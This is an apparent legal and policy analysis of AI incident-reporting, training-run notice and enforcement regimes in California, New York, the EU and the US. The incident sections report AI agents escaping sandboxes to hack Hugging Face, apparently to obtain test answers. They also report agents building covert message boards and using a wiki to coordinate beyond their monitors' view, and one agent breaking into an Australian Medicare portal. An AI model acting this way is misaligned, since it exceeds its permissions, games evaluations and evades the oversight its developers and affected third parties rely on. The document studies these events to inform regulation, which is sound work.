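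Under California's wording, a company could know the facts of an event for weeks while its lawyers consider whether the event meets the definition, then claim to have discovered the *critical safety incident* only when they finished. New York's second trigger is meant to prevent this. The New York act does not specify that the earlier of its two dates applies, although the legislature wrote "whichever occurs earlier" in the rule on renewing registrations. A developer might try to rely on the later date, but a court would probably reject that argument because it would leave the second trigger with almost no effect.

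The 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, not necessarily to Cal OES or DIGIT. It is required only if a critical safety incident has occurred. If a developer learns that someone who stole its model's weights is using the model to prepare a poisoning, the 24-hour rule does not apply until somebody is hurt, because the theft does not count as a critical safety incident before then.

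### The EU's serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act's definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out in a client alert, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads directly or indirectly to

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
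- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death or one serious illness is enough, and the Act sets no minimum sum for damage to property.

Signatories of the code of practice must meet the fixed deadlines in the table. They must file an initial report even if they have only reasonable grounds to suspect that their model caused the harm. They must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

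The EU also asks for much more than the states do. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists contents that include the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. The provider must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs that contributed and any safeguards that failed. Officials could use this analysis to warn other developers, which they could hardly do with the short statement the states require.

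### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, which can act on a computer by themselves, in an isolated environment called a sandbox. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI said the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prerelease model, both of which refused fewer hacking requests than usual. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July.

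SB 53 was in force at the time. Even if the models exceeded 10^26 operations, the first and third kinds of incident did not apply, because there is no report of death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but SB 53 counts loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone.

The second kind did not apply either, because although a cyberattack without human oversight is on the list of catastrophic events, the harm was far below the scale the statute requires. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

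It is difficult to say whether the agents used deception. Drawing on a talk by two OpenAI employees, Küsters describes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* how the agents turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where they shared ways of breaking out. OpenAI's monitoring system did not detect this. The agents certainly subverted the company's controls, but that does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. Küsters reports that concealment was not the main problem, since the agents acknowledged in some of their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. The case for a report would be much stronger if investigators found that agents had disguised their messages to mislead the monitors.

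The exception for evaluations would probably not have helped OpenAI. It covers a test designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. The attack also demonstrated increased risk, because hundreds of agents had coordinated against a real company. Whether OpenAI had to report therefore depends on whether the behavior was "deceptive". On the public facts, OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report. New York's law uses the same definition, so it would have led to the same answer had it been in force.

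### Whether the EU duty covered an unreleased model

Küsters argues that the case probably fell outside the EU duty too. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and he reads Article 55 as applying only to models already on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape is unlikely to qualify.

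His argument works for the prerelease model but less well for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI could answer that the test version with reduced refusals was a research tool, not the product on sale. But the Commission treats later modifications as part of the same model, and the definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes. OpenAI's better defence is that the unreleased model took most of the actions, and that the limited damage at Hugging Face was not serious harm to property.

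If the duty applied, the code's deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach was five days. OpenAI has signed the whole code and knew of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest, so its initial report would have been due by 26 July.

### What reached the authorities

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The AI Office may already have received a report without his knowing, because incident reports are confidential and members of Parliament would not normally see them. Commissioner Virkkunen later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, which may include this one.

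The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a report on a different case. Over two months in the spring, OpenAI agents filled a dormant German wiki with thousands of posts to pass messages to one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts that outside researchers published the story in September, and that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode publicly. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not reveal when OpenAI filed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company met the "without undue delay" standard. OpenAI filed even though the episode caused no measurable harm, which suggests that a company under public scrutiny may report more than the definition clearly requires.

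It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed anything about Hugging Face with Cal OES, whose portal is confidential. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other powers. He served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, the company had made 27 of these cases public, and the total does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

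Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major laboratory faces the same problem (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has tested the allegations.

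The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. This is weak evidence that the state thinks SB 53 doesn't cover the intrusion, since a prosecutor may prefer a law with a lower burden of proof or better remedies. But if the 80 cases had been reportable, the state would have been entitled to an account of each without a subpoena.

### The Medicare portal and the problem of delay

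An earlier incident in Australia shows that a short deadline helps little if a company is slow to notice what its agents have done. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and arranged into a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September.

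The total delay was 83 days, and about 54 of them passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. None of the statutory deadlines would have started running in that period unless someone at the company already knew of the incident. Counted from 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, the EU code's five days on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August, all at least two weeks before Australia heard of the incident.

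The two state laws would not have required a report. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The incident would not fit the fourth kind either, because that definition concerns deception of the model's own developer, and the agent got around the Australian website's controls. Even if the incident had qualified, the report would have gone to an American state agency, and neither law requires a developer to tell the victim.

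Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and Services Australia did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. A dedicated portal like those in California and New York would have shortened the delay on the Australian side, if trained staff had read the reports promptly.

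### How serious an incident should be

The case for a high threshold is that models misbehave all the time during testing. If a company that runs billions of tests had to report every attempt to get around a restriction, it would file an enormous number of reports, and officials could miss the one that mattered. The AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models has 36 people, according to TNW, and DIGIT is smaller. A low threshold could also discourage companies from looking for misbehaviour, since they would have to report everything they found.

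Those problems depend on which incidents must be reported. If ten developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, an agency would receive 800 reports, or about three per working day. A small team could manage that, particularly if the reports were short. But a duty to report every refused instruction or failed escape attempt would be unworkable.

The argument for including near misses is that they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Küsters compares AI testing with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. US laboratories must report certain releases of dangerous pathogens even if nobody falls ill. The Hugging Face case included an earlier warning. OpenAI had found the agents' message board, reset it and closed the flaws behind it, but within two days a model that was still running rebuilt the board, and the shared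 hacking resumed. A report at that point might not have reached an official who could stop the attack, but it could have prompted other developers to check their sandboxes.

A more recent episode happened during a training run. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. The incident would probably not be reportable in either state because no harm followed. But it showed that the company's alarm did not automatically stop the training, a weakness that a regulator would want to know about.

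OpenAI has proposed extending SB 53 to some near misses. It asked California to require companies to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would cover the intrusion into Hugging Face and probably the Medicare case, but hardly the wiki case. The quoted proposal would also require companies only to monitor for such conduct, not to report it. In September, OpenAI promised under a voluntary framework to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

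A workable compromise would keep the short deadlines for actual harm and successful intrusions into other people's systems, and let developers list other losses of control in their quarterly summaries. The states would still learn of most incidents after the event, but they would receive the information routinely instead of relying on researchers, victims or a lawsuit to find it.

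## What each government would know about one training run

A hypothetical training run shows how these filings would fit together. An American company finalizes its training plan on 1 February 2027. Starting on 1 May, it trains a new model for 120 days on the 50,000 chips from the earlier example, using about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Its staff start using the model on 15 September, and customers in the United States and the EU get access to it on 1 December.

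The company has revenue far above $500 million, has signed the EU's code of practice, and has registered in New York, where some of its engineers work. California's law doesn't depend on such a local link. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the law's drafters meant it to reach beyond the state's borders.

### The calendar

The table shows what each government would know if the proposed BIS rule were in force, the company filed everything on the last permitted day, BIS sent its questions on the day a notice arrived, and California received summaries on New York's schedule. Each entry shows only what is new.

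| Date | Stage | BIS | EU AI Office | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 February | Planning | — | — | Registration statement (New York); framework on the company's website |
| 1 February | Plan fixed | — | — | — |
| 15 February | | — | Compute estimate and method | — |
| 22 March | | — | Framework: risk levels, precautions, forecasts | — |
| 15 April | | Notice of a planned run above 10^26 operations | — | — |
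| 1 May | Training begins | — | — | — |
| 15 May | | Answers on the run, its security, the weights and any test results | — | — |
| 28 June | Run passes 10^26 | — | — | Duty to report incidents now covers this model |
| 15 July | | Second notice; answers by 14 August | — | — |
| 28 August | Training ends | — | — | — |
| 15 September | Internal use begins | — | — | — |
| 15 October | | Third notice; answers by 14 November | — | — |
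| 30 October | | — | — | Summary of any internal-use assessment made by 30 September |
| 1 December | Release | — | Model Report | Transparency report, open to everyone |

When training begins on 1 May, the AI Office has a number, a calculation and the company's general plan for managing risk. BIS has an email, and California and New York have nothing that mentions the run.

The AI Office learns of this American run 59 days before BIS does, because the company finalized its plan just after a quarterly filing date.

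The AI Office might also have had an earlier hint from the Model Report for the company's previous model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a Model Report to describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ from its present ones. If the company released its previous model in December 2026, that report covered the period in which the new run started. But a sentence or two might have satisfied the requirement.

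Two of the later entries are less certain than they look because BIS described the contents of a notice in two different ways. Its introduction to the proposed rule in the Federal Register includes the quarter just ended as well as plans for the next six months, but the regulation's text on the contents of a notice mentions only planned activities. A company with no further run planned could therefore argue in October that it had nothing to report, and BIS might never ask about tests on the finished model. This might not happen often, since a company of this size would probably be planning another run.

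The states' summary could also come much later. If the company finishes its assessment on 2 October, the summary isn't due until 30 January 2028, two months after the release.

### What an official would need to judge the plan

To judge the run on 1 May, an official would need to know more than its size. Some training data, such as laboratory protocols for working with pathogens, can teach a model dangerous skills. A forecast of the model's abilities would help the official decide which experts to consult. Security matters from the first weeks, since a thief can copy an unfinished model. The official would also want to know which test results would make the company stop, and what it will let the model do internally before outsiders can use it.

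| Information | BIS | EU AI Office | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and method | That the run exceeds 10^26 operations; more if BIS asks | Both, from 15 February | Neither |
| Data of concern | If BIS asks | In general terms at release; possibly earlier on request | No |
| Expected capabilities | Test results, but a forecast only if BIS asks | Forecast of when the company will reach a higher risk level; test results at release | Summary of test results at release |
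| Weight security | Measures for this run, from 15 May | General measures in the Framework; details at release | General practice in the public framework |
| Stopping conditions | If BIS asks | Acceptable risk and precautions, in the Framework | Thresholds and mitigations in the public framework |
| Planned internal use | If BIS asks | At release, 11 weeks after use began | General policy in advance; a summary after use began |

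Compute is the only item that any of these authorities would be sure to have in full before training starts. BIS could have asked about all six items because its list of topics was open-ended, but it would have received the answers two weeks into the run.

The AI Office could work out more by reading the Framework and the notice together. If the company predicts in its Framework that it will reach a new level of risk in the second half of 2027, and then gives notice of a run of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the prediction probably refers to the model from that run. The company must also state in the Framework whether input from governments influences its decision to proceed, though it may answer that it doesn't.

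The notifications cover internal use least well. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models, but by the time it files the report, the company may already have used the model for 11 weeks to help build its successor.

### Proposals for a fuller notice

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report, with an entry for "current and upcoming training runs". That entry covers the model's architecture, compute, data collection and filtering, human feedback, training objectives and training techniques. An appendix on biology lists all biology-related data used in training, including papers and experimental protocols. Another, on cybersecurity, lists the hardware, the software components, the locations of the data centres, any known vulnerabilities and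 a justification for using vulnerable products.

Only governments would receive these details, while other developers and independent experts would get the parts about risks and safeguards. Three of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind at the time, so the list reflects some experience of what information a developer can provide.

The biology appendix would fill the gap on data, but the list doesn't include stopping conditions. Kolt and colleagues also leave the timing open, asking whether reports should be due a set number of days before or after deployment, or when a model reaches some level of capability or risk. Under either rule, the reports on the invented run might arrive after training had ended.

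For internal use, the most detailed proposal is by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They would ask a company

- which tasks it gives its internal models, and which uses it prohibits;
- whether the models typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days;
- what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews;
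- how it has tested its safeguards, for instance by trying to get a model to fool its monitors;
- roughly how many employees have access.

They also suggest new benchmark scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that is sooner.

Some of these questions are worth asking before a run begins, because older models now help to train new ones. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could insert vulnerabilities into the code or poison the training data. BIS's question about protecting the integrity of training comes closest to covering this risk, but BIS seems to have had outside attackers in mind.

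A single filing before the run would still miss much of what happens later. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that developers keep fine-tuning, connecting and copying their internal systems, without the stable versions that customers demand. Internal use at a real company might therefore have no clear starting date like 15 September, and staff might have been using partly trained versions since June.

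A useful notice could be much shorter than the two lists combined. For the invented run, it might give

- the estimated compute and method, and the planned start and end dates;
- whether the training data include specialised material on pathogens or hacking, and why;
- the expected range of results on a few tests of dangerous abilities, based on smaller models;
- whom the company is protecting the weights against, and how;
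- the test results that would make it pause, and who would take that decision;
- which older models will work on the run, and when staff will start using the new one.

At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs nearly $300 million. A company about to spend that much should already know most of these answers. If it has no stopping conditions and leaves that answer blank, officials would still learn something important.

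### The case against earlier and fuller notice

The company's plans might change after it files the February notice. It might extend the run to 150 days, which would raise the total to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or find a fault in the data in the third week and start again. An official relying on the notice would then be working from a plan the company had dropped. Under the European Commission's code, the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. A duty to correct the notice after any material change would do more to keep the official's information current, with little burden on the company.

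Companies may also forecast as little as possible because they fear punishment for a forecast that turns out wrong. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A law on training notices could use the same exemption. Kolt and colleagues likewise propose protecting companies from liability arising from their reports.

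Capabilities are harder to forecast, because scaling laws predict a model's average error much better than they predict whether it will be able to plan a cyberattack, for example. The EU's code lets companies give time ranges or probability distributions and requires them to state their assumptions. This reflects the uncertainty honestly, but a very wide range gives officials little to act on, and a forecast that is too low could falsely reassure them.

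This is a good reason to ask for test results during the run as well as advance notice. The 90-day interval that Charnock and colleagues suggest for internal models would produce only one report before training ended. Reports at fixed amounts of compute would work better, for example when the run passes 10^26 operations in late June and again when it finishes. Signatories of the EU's code already have to run quick tests at chosen points, so they would only need to send the results.

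Such a duty could discourage testing, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, so the authority would have to specify a minimum set of tests.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, objected to BIS's use of computing thresholds as the trigger. But the weaknesses of compute as a measure matter most when a notice contains only a compute estimate. Officials would depend less on that estimate if the notice also included data, test results and stopping conditions.

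The most serious objection is the risk of theft, which the trade associations had already raised against the BIS rule. Someone who stole the information on Kolt and colleagues' list would also get training methods and known security flaws. They suggest dividing the information among agencies, so that only some officials see the reports on dangerous capabilities. That would limit the damage from any one theft but give thieves more agencies to target.

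A leak could also help a company's rivals. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a company's compute and model families could reveal a new pre-training run well before release. They also warn that news of a shift towards internal use might push competitors to make the same shift faster. They recommend publishing only summaries and giving regulators the sensitive parts in confidence.

Leaving the most valuable details with the company and letting officials inspect them there would be safer still. The short notice above doesn't require the architecture, the training objectives or a list of unpatched flaws. There is some evidence that inspection can also find more than a form would. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several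 new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had agreed to this, but a government would need legal powers to require it of a less willing company.

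## What agencies can do with the information

The European Commission already has the legal power to inspect a company's model even if the company objects. BIS had wide investigative powers to back up its survey but proposed to rely on written questions. Cal OES and DIGIT can mainly read what developers send them and pass it on. None of the four agencies has a clear power to stop a training run.

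| Power | BIS | EU AI Office | Cal OES | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the company for more | Yes | Yes | None stated | Yes, but the act states no duty to answer |
| Inspect premises | Yes | Not for models | None stated | None stated |
| Test the model | Unclear | Yes | None stated | None stated |
| Block a release | No | Yes | None stated | None stated |
| Stop a training run | No | Doubtful | None stated | None stated |

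The table covers only the laws under which companies file. Other officials may have more power under other laws, as California's attorney general showed when he subpoenaed OpenAI.

### What BIS could have done

BIS could have done more than send questionnaires, because Section 705 of the Defense Production Act also lets the government issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony, and inspect records, premises and property. If a company had reported that its model weights were on an isolated network, for example, BIS could have sent inspectors to the data centre to check.

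Officials must define the scope and purpose of such an inquiry in advance and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. An inspection aimed at AI safety in general would also have strengthened critics' argument that the government was stretching the Act.

Section 705 only lets the government gather information. If BIS had learned of a badly protected training run, it could have warned the company and briefed the President, but it could not have used Section 705 to order a delay. Title I of the Act, which gives federal contracts priority, exists to obtain supplies and would have been a poor tool for stopping dangerous work.

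### Requests for information in the EU

After a company notifies the European Commission's AI Office, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the office request the technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, by a deadline that it sets. The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending the request. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

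In the invented example, the notice arrives on 15 February and training begins 75 days later. If the AI Office sent questions the next day with a three-week deadline, it would have the answers by 9 March, more than seven weeks before the run. It could ask about the expected capabilities and the data, which the notice leaves out, if the questions helped it assess compliance.

The Commission first used this power on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out. Commissioner Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn the following weekend (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), which may explain Mondaq's date.

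More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. A Commission spokesman, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, gave this figure as the total for questions about copyright and training data and questions about safety and security. Mondaq applies it only to companies that received the copyright and training data questions, but the spokesman's account is the better evidence. His account does not show how many companies received the safety questions.

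The safety questions concerned

- how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks;
- how they use outside experts to evaluate the models;
- how they monitor the models once they are on the market.

Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The public accounts don't mention questions about training-run notices, so the Commission may not yet have used its new power to look for missing notices.

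### What a "simple" request means

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if it answers falsely. It must answer a request the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction for some of the AI *systems* (products built on models) that the AI Office supervises.

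Article 91, which covers the models themselves, does not make this distinction and states that the provider "shall supply" the information. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen also said that information requests would become mandatory in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The companies therefore almost certainly had to answer, whatever the title suggested, and Mondaq warns that they could be fined for ignoring a request.

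A company that failed to reply could still argue that the Commission's wording of the title led it to think a reply was optional. A formal decision would remove that excuse, but the company could challenge the decision in court.

The spokesman also cited the requests' simple form as a reason for not naming the recipients. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

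The companies replied, and ECO reported that the AI Office was still analysing the answers in early November. On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, and which incidents had happened in Europe. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls the inquiry an investigation, but Virkkunen described a formal investigation as a possible later step. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced one.

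The two rounds of questions were 74 days apart. At that pace, the AI Office could send only one set of follow-up questions during a 120-day run.

### Access to the model

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to test a model to assess a provider's compliance when the information the provider has supplied is insufficient. The office can also test models to investigate systemic risks across the Union, in particular after the scientific panel has sent a formal alert. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

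*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the European Commission demand the weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and it can set a minimum speed so that the company can't obstruct the tests with a slow connection.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This protects the tests, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass them.

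Outside experts may carry out an evaluation for the Commission. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership or staff with a provider, and any contract with one in the preceding 12 months. Such links don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because many people who know how to test these models have probably worked with the companies that make them. The company can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an expert's appointment if their independence is in serious doubt.

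The AI Office has less power than BIS had to check claims about hardware. Mondaq says the office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system, but lists no such power for models. An official who doubted a company's compute estimate could therefore demand its records but could not use these inspection powers to count its chips.

The office can also check a company's answers against other sources. Mätzler reports that the office has opened one tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain about the model's provider. But they would seldom know about a training run, so an employee is more likely to report a missing notice.

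### Restricting a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- restriction of the model's availability on the market, or its withdrawal or recall.

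A company that refuses to take the requested measures can be fined. A company can also offer its own commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

A dangerous model might reach the market before its evaluation is finished. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on releasing the model, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. A provider's failure to give notice of a training run could be enough to show the breach, but the Commission would still have to show the risk separately.

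A company would have a reasonable argument against such an order. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission may use an implementing regulation only to settle the details of powers the Act already gives it. The Court of Justice might decide that a power to block a release is too important to create through an implementing regulation.

### Whether these powers reach a model in training

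Requests for information are the easiest of these powers to apply to an unfinished model, because they concern the provider's compliance, and the provider must notify before training ends. Article 92 does not expressly require a model to be on the market either, so the AI Office could ask to test an intermediate version.

The power to restrict a model is much less suited to a training run. The Commission can't recall a model that hasn't been released. It could try to forbid a release in the EU, but the company could finish the run and sell the model elsewhere. Mitigation measures are more promising, because a company can improve the security of its weights during training. The article doesn't define mitigation, so the Commission might even ask for a pause. But it would first have to complete an evaluation and find a serious concern, which would be hard to do within a 120-day run.

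Commission officials have also described the Act's reach differently. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen defended the Act in October by pointing out that its rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. Under the Commission's guidelines, that lifecycle begins with pre-training. But an unnamed Commission official, quoted by Punto Informatico, said the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

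The guidelines are better evidence of the Commission's position than an anonymous remark. The official may also have meant only the duties on risks and incidents, since advance notice would be pointless if the Act applied only after an escape. But if the remark reflects how the AI Office works in practice, a company that files a notice can expect questions and conversations during training, and stronger measures only after something goes wrong.

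### What the states can do

Cal OES and DIGIT must review the incident reports that developers send them. Neither law expressly requires them to review the summaries of risk from internal use, though staff would presumably read them.

If a report is unclear, DIGIT can question the company's contact persons. The New York State Senate's text makes the first contact responsible for receiving enquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies, but it doesn't explicitly require the company to answer. DIGIT could issue a rule requiring answers, but Cal OES could not.

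The new research centre at Binghamton could help DIGIT check companies' claims about released models, which its researchers can test like any other customer. To test a model in training or internal use, they would need the company's permission, because the act contains no right of access like the one in Article 92.

Neither law lets its agency order a developer to stop. Even if a company trains a model in New York without registering, the act provides only for money penalties.

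### Secrecy and sharing

All four regimes keep most filings from the public. The Defense Production Act's ban on disclosure covers survey answers, and both state laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The Commission could refuse a request for a notice under the exceptions for commercial interests and investigations in the EU's general law on access to documents.

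The agencies can share more with other officials. SB 53 lets Cal OES send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York's law lets DIGIT send both to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, based on factors such as the severity of the incident and any continuing risk. DIGIT must also consider sending them to the attorney general.

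New York's wording does not limit sharing to American authorities. In the invented example, DIGIT could forward the company's summary to the AI Office on 30 October, a month before the Model Report is due. The AI Office would then learn about the risks of internal use early enough to ask questions before the release. But New York can't control disclosure under another government's records law, so DIGIT would need an assurance of secrecy before sending anything sensitive.

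Companies' answers to the AI Office can also reach outsiders if the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The accused company has a right to see the evidence, which may include documents from its rivals. To protect business secrets, the implementing regulation lets only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the unredacted file. They may not share its contents with the company and must tell the Commission if they go to work for the company within three years after the investigation ends. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

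These protections address some of the industry's concerns about leaks to competitors. They offer less protection against hackers, who would look for the same files on the Commission's computers. The regulation requires outside evaluators to maintain security protocols too, since anyone with access to a model's weights is also a target.

### The annual reports

The public should learn a little from annual reports. California's reports begin in January 2027, and New York's begin a year later. Both must contain anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents the agency has reviewed.

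California's first report may contain little, because the definition of an incident is so narrow that the total could be zero even in a year when AI agents broke into other companies' systems. If there were only one incident, the agency would have to describe it without identifying the developer, which is difficult in an industry with so few large companies.

New York's report could be more useful because DIGIT must include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the act it recommends. The report could, for example, describe what the internal-use summaries have in common or explain which missing facts made them hard to assess. DIGIT must send the report to the governor and legislative leaders, but the act doesn't expressly require DIGIT to publish it. Neither state's agency has to say how many training runs took place, and neither would have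 the filings needed to count them.

### Staff and expertise

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Virkkunen answered a European Parliament question this year, according to Agence Europe. If that number stayed the same while the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rose to the projected median of 165 by the end of 2028, the office would have about four models for each safety employee. It could manage that if most notices required no follow-up, but a single thorough evaluation could occupy several specialists for weeks.

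The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission's work on advanced models, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The adviser is apparently Professor Abate, whom the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes as an engineer and computer scientist with a doctorate from Berkeley.

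The scientific panel has experience that the office would struggle to hire. Uuk identifies Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair, and Punto Informatico lists the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among its members. Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents at several AI companies and independent evaluators. Its members advise the Commission alongside their other work, so they can't replace permanent staff who read each filing as it arrives.

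State agencies have fewer resources. Cal OES mostly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and there is no public count of how many of its staff understand frontier models. DIGIT has only begun to hire. Developers pay its costs, so its growth should not depend on tax revenue, but it will have to compete with them for people who know how to test models.

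## Penalties for false, late or missing filings

A company that breaks a filing duty mainly risks a fine, ranging from $1,000 a day in New York to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the EU. Under the Defense Production Act, which the executive order relied on, a person could also have gone to prison. The California and New York columns below apply to large frontier developers.

| Fault | Defense Production Act | EU AI Act | California | New York |
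|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filing | If wilful, up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; also $1,000 a day for a missing registration statement |
| Late filing | The same | The same | The same | The same; the daily penalty runs until the company files |
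| False filing | Up to five years in prison under the general law on false statements to federal officials | The same | The same, for materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the company's framework | The same as in California; also $1,000 a day until the company corrects a false registration statement |
| No answer to a follow-up | The same as for no filing | The same, for requests under Article 91 | None stated | None stated |

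A company could have paid more than the $10,000 fine in section 705 of the Defense Production Act. For a company convicted of an offence of this grade, general federal sentencing rules allow a fine of up to $200,000 or twice what it gained from the offence.

Article 101 of the AI Act has given the Commission the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. A company that failed to file a notice due in August 2025 but filed it in July 2026 is therefore probably safe from a fine. A company that still hasn't filed is breaking the law, and the Commission could fine it for the period since 2 August 2026.

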